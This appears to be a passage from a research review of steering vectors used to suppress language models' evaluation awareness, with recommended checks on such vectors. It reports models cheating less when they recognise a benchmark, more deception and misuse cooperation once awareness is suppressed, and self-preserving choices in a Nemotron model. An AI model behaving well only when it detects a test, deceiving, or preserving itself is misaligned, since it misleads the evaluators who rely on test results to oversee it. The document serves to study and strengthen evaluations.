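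A vector that strengthens refusal isn't necessarily an improvement. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a quick experiment with an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). Evaluators can't solve this by reading what a model writes, because models can act on the recognition without mentioning it, as *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) points out.

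Subtracting a vector for test-awareness might reveal behaviour that a test would otherwise miss. The clearest evidence comes from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (2026), in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints, a kind of annotation in computer code, more often in tests than in real use. Steering then made it behave in tests as it did in real use. They could judge whether steering worked because they knew which behaviour it should produce. They also built the vector from the model as it was before this training, so the trained model could not have hidden the concept from them. However, the difference in behaviour was harmless and artificial, and an older vector may not always work on a newer model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), "evil" vectors taken from one model before the late stages of pretraining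 had almost no effect on the finished chatbot.

Anthropic has used the method on its own models. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* quotes the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model, as describing "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour after suppression, mainly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, suppression again increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. In Claude Opus 4.7, which followed soon afterwards, suppression increased deception more than in earlier models.

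More recent cards report growing test-awareness but give less information about its effects. In June, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being in a test much more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked test-awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether those transcripts make the model look slightly or much safer than it is.

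Suppressing test-awareness sometimes has no effect even though test-awareness can influence a model's behavior. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the test-awareness direction from Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, and the rate of self-preserving choices barely changed. Steering *towards* awareness lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Without steering, the model's replies rarely contained words that suggested awareness (0.8%), so there was probably little to suppress. Together, the results suggest that test-awareness can lower the rate but wasn't doing so in the original test. Suppression alone would have suggested that it has no influence on these choices.

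Test-awareness may also be more than one concept. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* (2026) derived a vector by contrasting prompts in which a program would grade the answers with prompts in which a human would. Steering Qwen3.6-27B towards the automated grader made its behaviour worse, whereas telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark made it cheat less. Subtracting the vector would steer the model towards a human evaluator, which is still a kind of test.

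### Would the deployed model behave the same way?

A steered model differs from the one people will use. If it behaves worse after suppression, the original model may have been holding back bad behavior during the test, or the vector may have changed something else.

The effects on refusal make the second explanation plausible. In the cards for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the clearest increases were in cooperation with misuse, which refusal normally prevents. If a test-awareness vector overlaps with the refusal direction, suppressing the vector would weaken refusal even in a model that behaved identically inside and outside tests. Such an overlap is plausible because safety tests contain many harmful requests, and a model may represent tests and harmful requests together.

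Anthropic's experiments included random vectors as controls, but these can't rule out the possibility that the test-awareness vector works through its overlap with refusal. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, a random vector's cosine with any fixed direction is typically about 0.016, so it hardly overlaps with the refusal direction. A better control would be a vector that overlaps with refusal as much as the test-awareness vector does but is unrelated to testing.

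A model might also detect the steering and treat it as a sign of a test. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained seven models to report steering vectors in their own activations. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for new concepts, with no false alarms on unsteered text. Because these models were trained for the task, the result doesn't show that ordinary models notice steering during safety tests. Detection didn't help the trained models resist steering, and on one benchmark they became easier to steer.

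Suppression is therefore better for flagging possible problems than for ruling them out. A large increase in harmful behaviour gives evaluators a reason to investigate, but a small increase is weak reassurance because the vector may have missed the kind of awareness that mattered.

Evaluators can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that evaluation awareness depended on how plausible the task was, and that removing the system prompt's instructions to reflect eliminated it even in capable models. This requires no direct intervention on the model's activations, although the new prompt could change behaviour for other reasons.

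### Checks before relying on a vector

Developers should test a vector with both signs and at several strengths. The Nemotron result shows why both signs matter. Testing at only one strength would miss reversals like the one in Llama after hallucination training, where the success rate of harmful requests fell from 61.0% to 14.5% as the strength of the added vector rose to 2.25, then rose to 22.0% at strength 3.

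Adding random vectors of the same length at the same layer tests whether any disturbance would have had the same effect as the steering vector, but not whether the steering vector represents its label. To test that, *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) builds a second vector in the same way for a rival target and compares how far each one moves the model towards the first target. The vectors for rival ethical frameworks were interchangeable. A developer who had compared one of them only with random vectors might have concluded that it promoted a particular framework.

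*SteerCheck* (2026) examines another control, which uses the same examples but randomises the signs of their differences. This control can retain much of the original vector. If three pairs all have the difference d and one sign is flipped, their average is d/3, which becomes d again when rescaled to the original length. Developers should therefore measure the cosine between the control and the original vector before using the control.

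Results should cover individual inputs as well as averages, because some vectors move almost half the inputs the wrong way. The number of requests that became more dangerous is what matters for a safeguard, even if a larger number became safer.

Tests for side effects should cover more than general knowledge. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) distinguish preserving fluency and unrelated abilities from preserving behaviour closely related to the target, where they think damage is easier to miss. A chatbot should therefore be tested on several refusal benchmarks and a set of harmless requests. Testers should also confirm that the steering was active during each test. In the results of Li and colleagues, every Qwen model's score on a trivia benchmark was the same to a tenth of a point with and without each reported vector, while MMLU accuracy for Qwen 7B ranged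 from 42.9% to 58.4%. Such unchanged scores may mean that the vector wasn't being applied.

Finally, developers should check where the steered activations land. They can record the range of h·v, the position along the vector, on ordinary text and see whether steering moves activations outside it. If a vector was present during training, they should also check the finished model without it. When Grant and colleagues forced the training push in one direction for more than one pass through the data, the activations moved far along that direction and the model's replies became incoherent. A vector that was too strong had the same effect. Capping activations, as in the experiments with the Assistant Axis, limits this risk.
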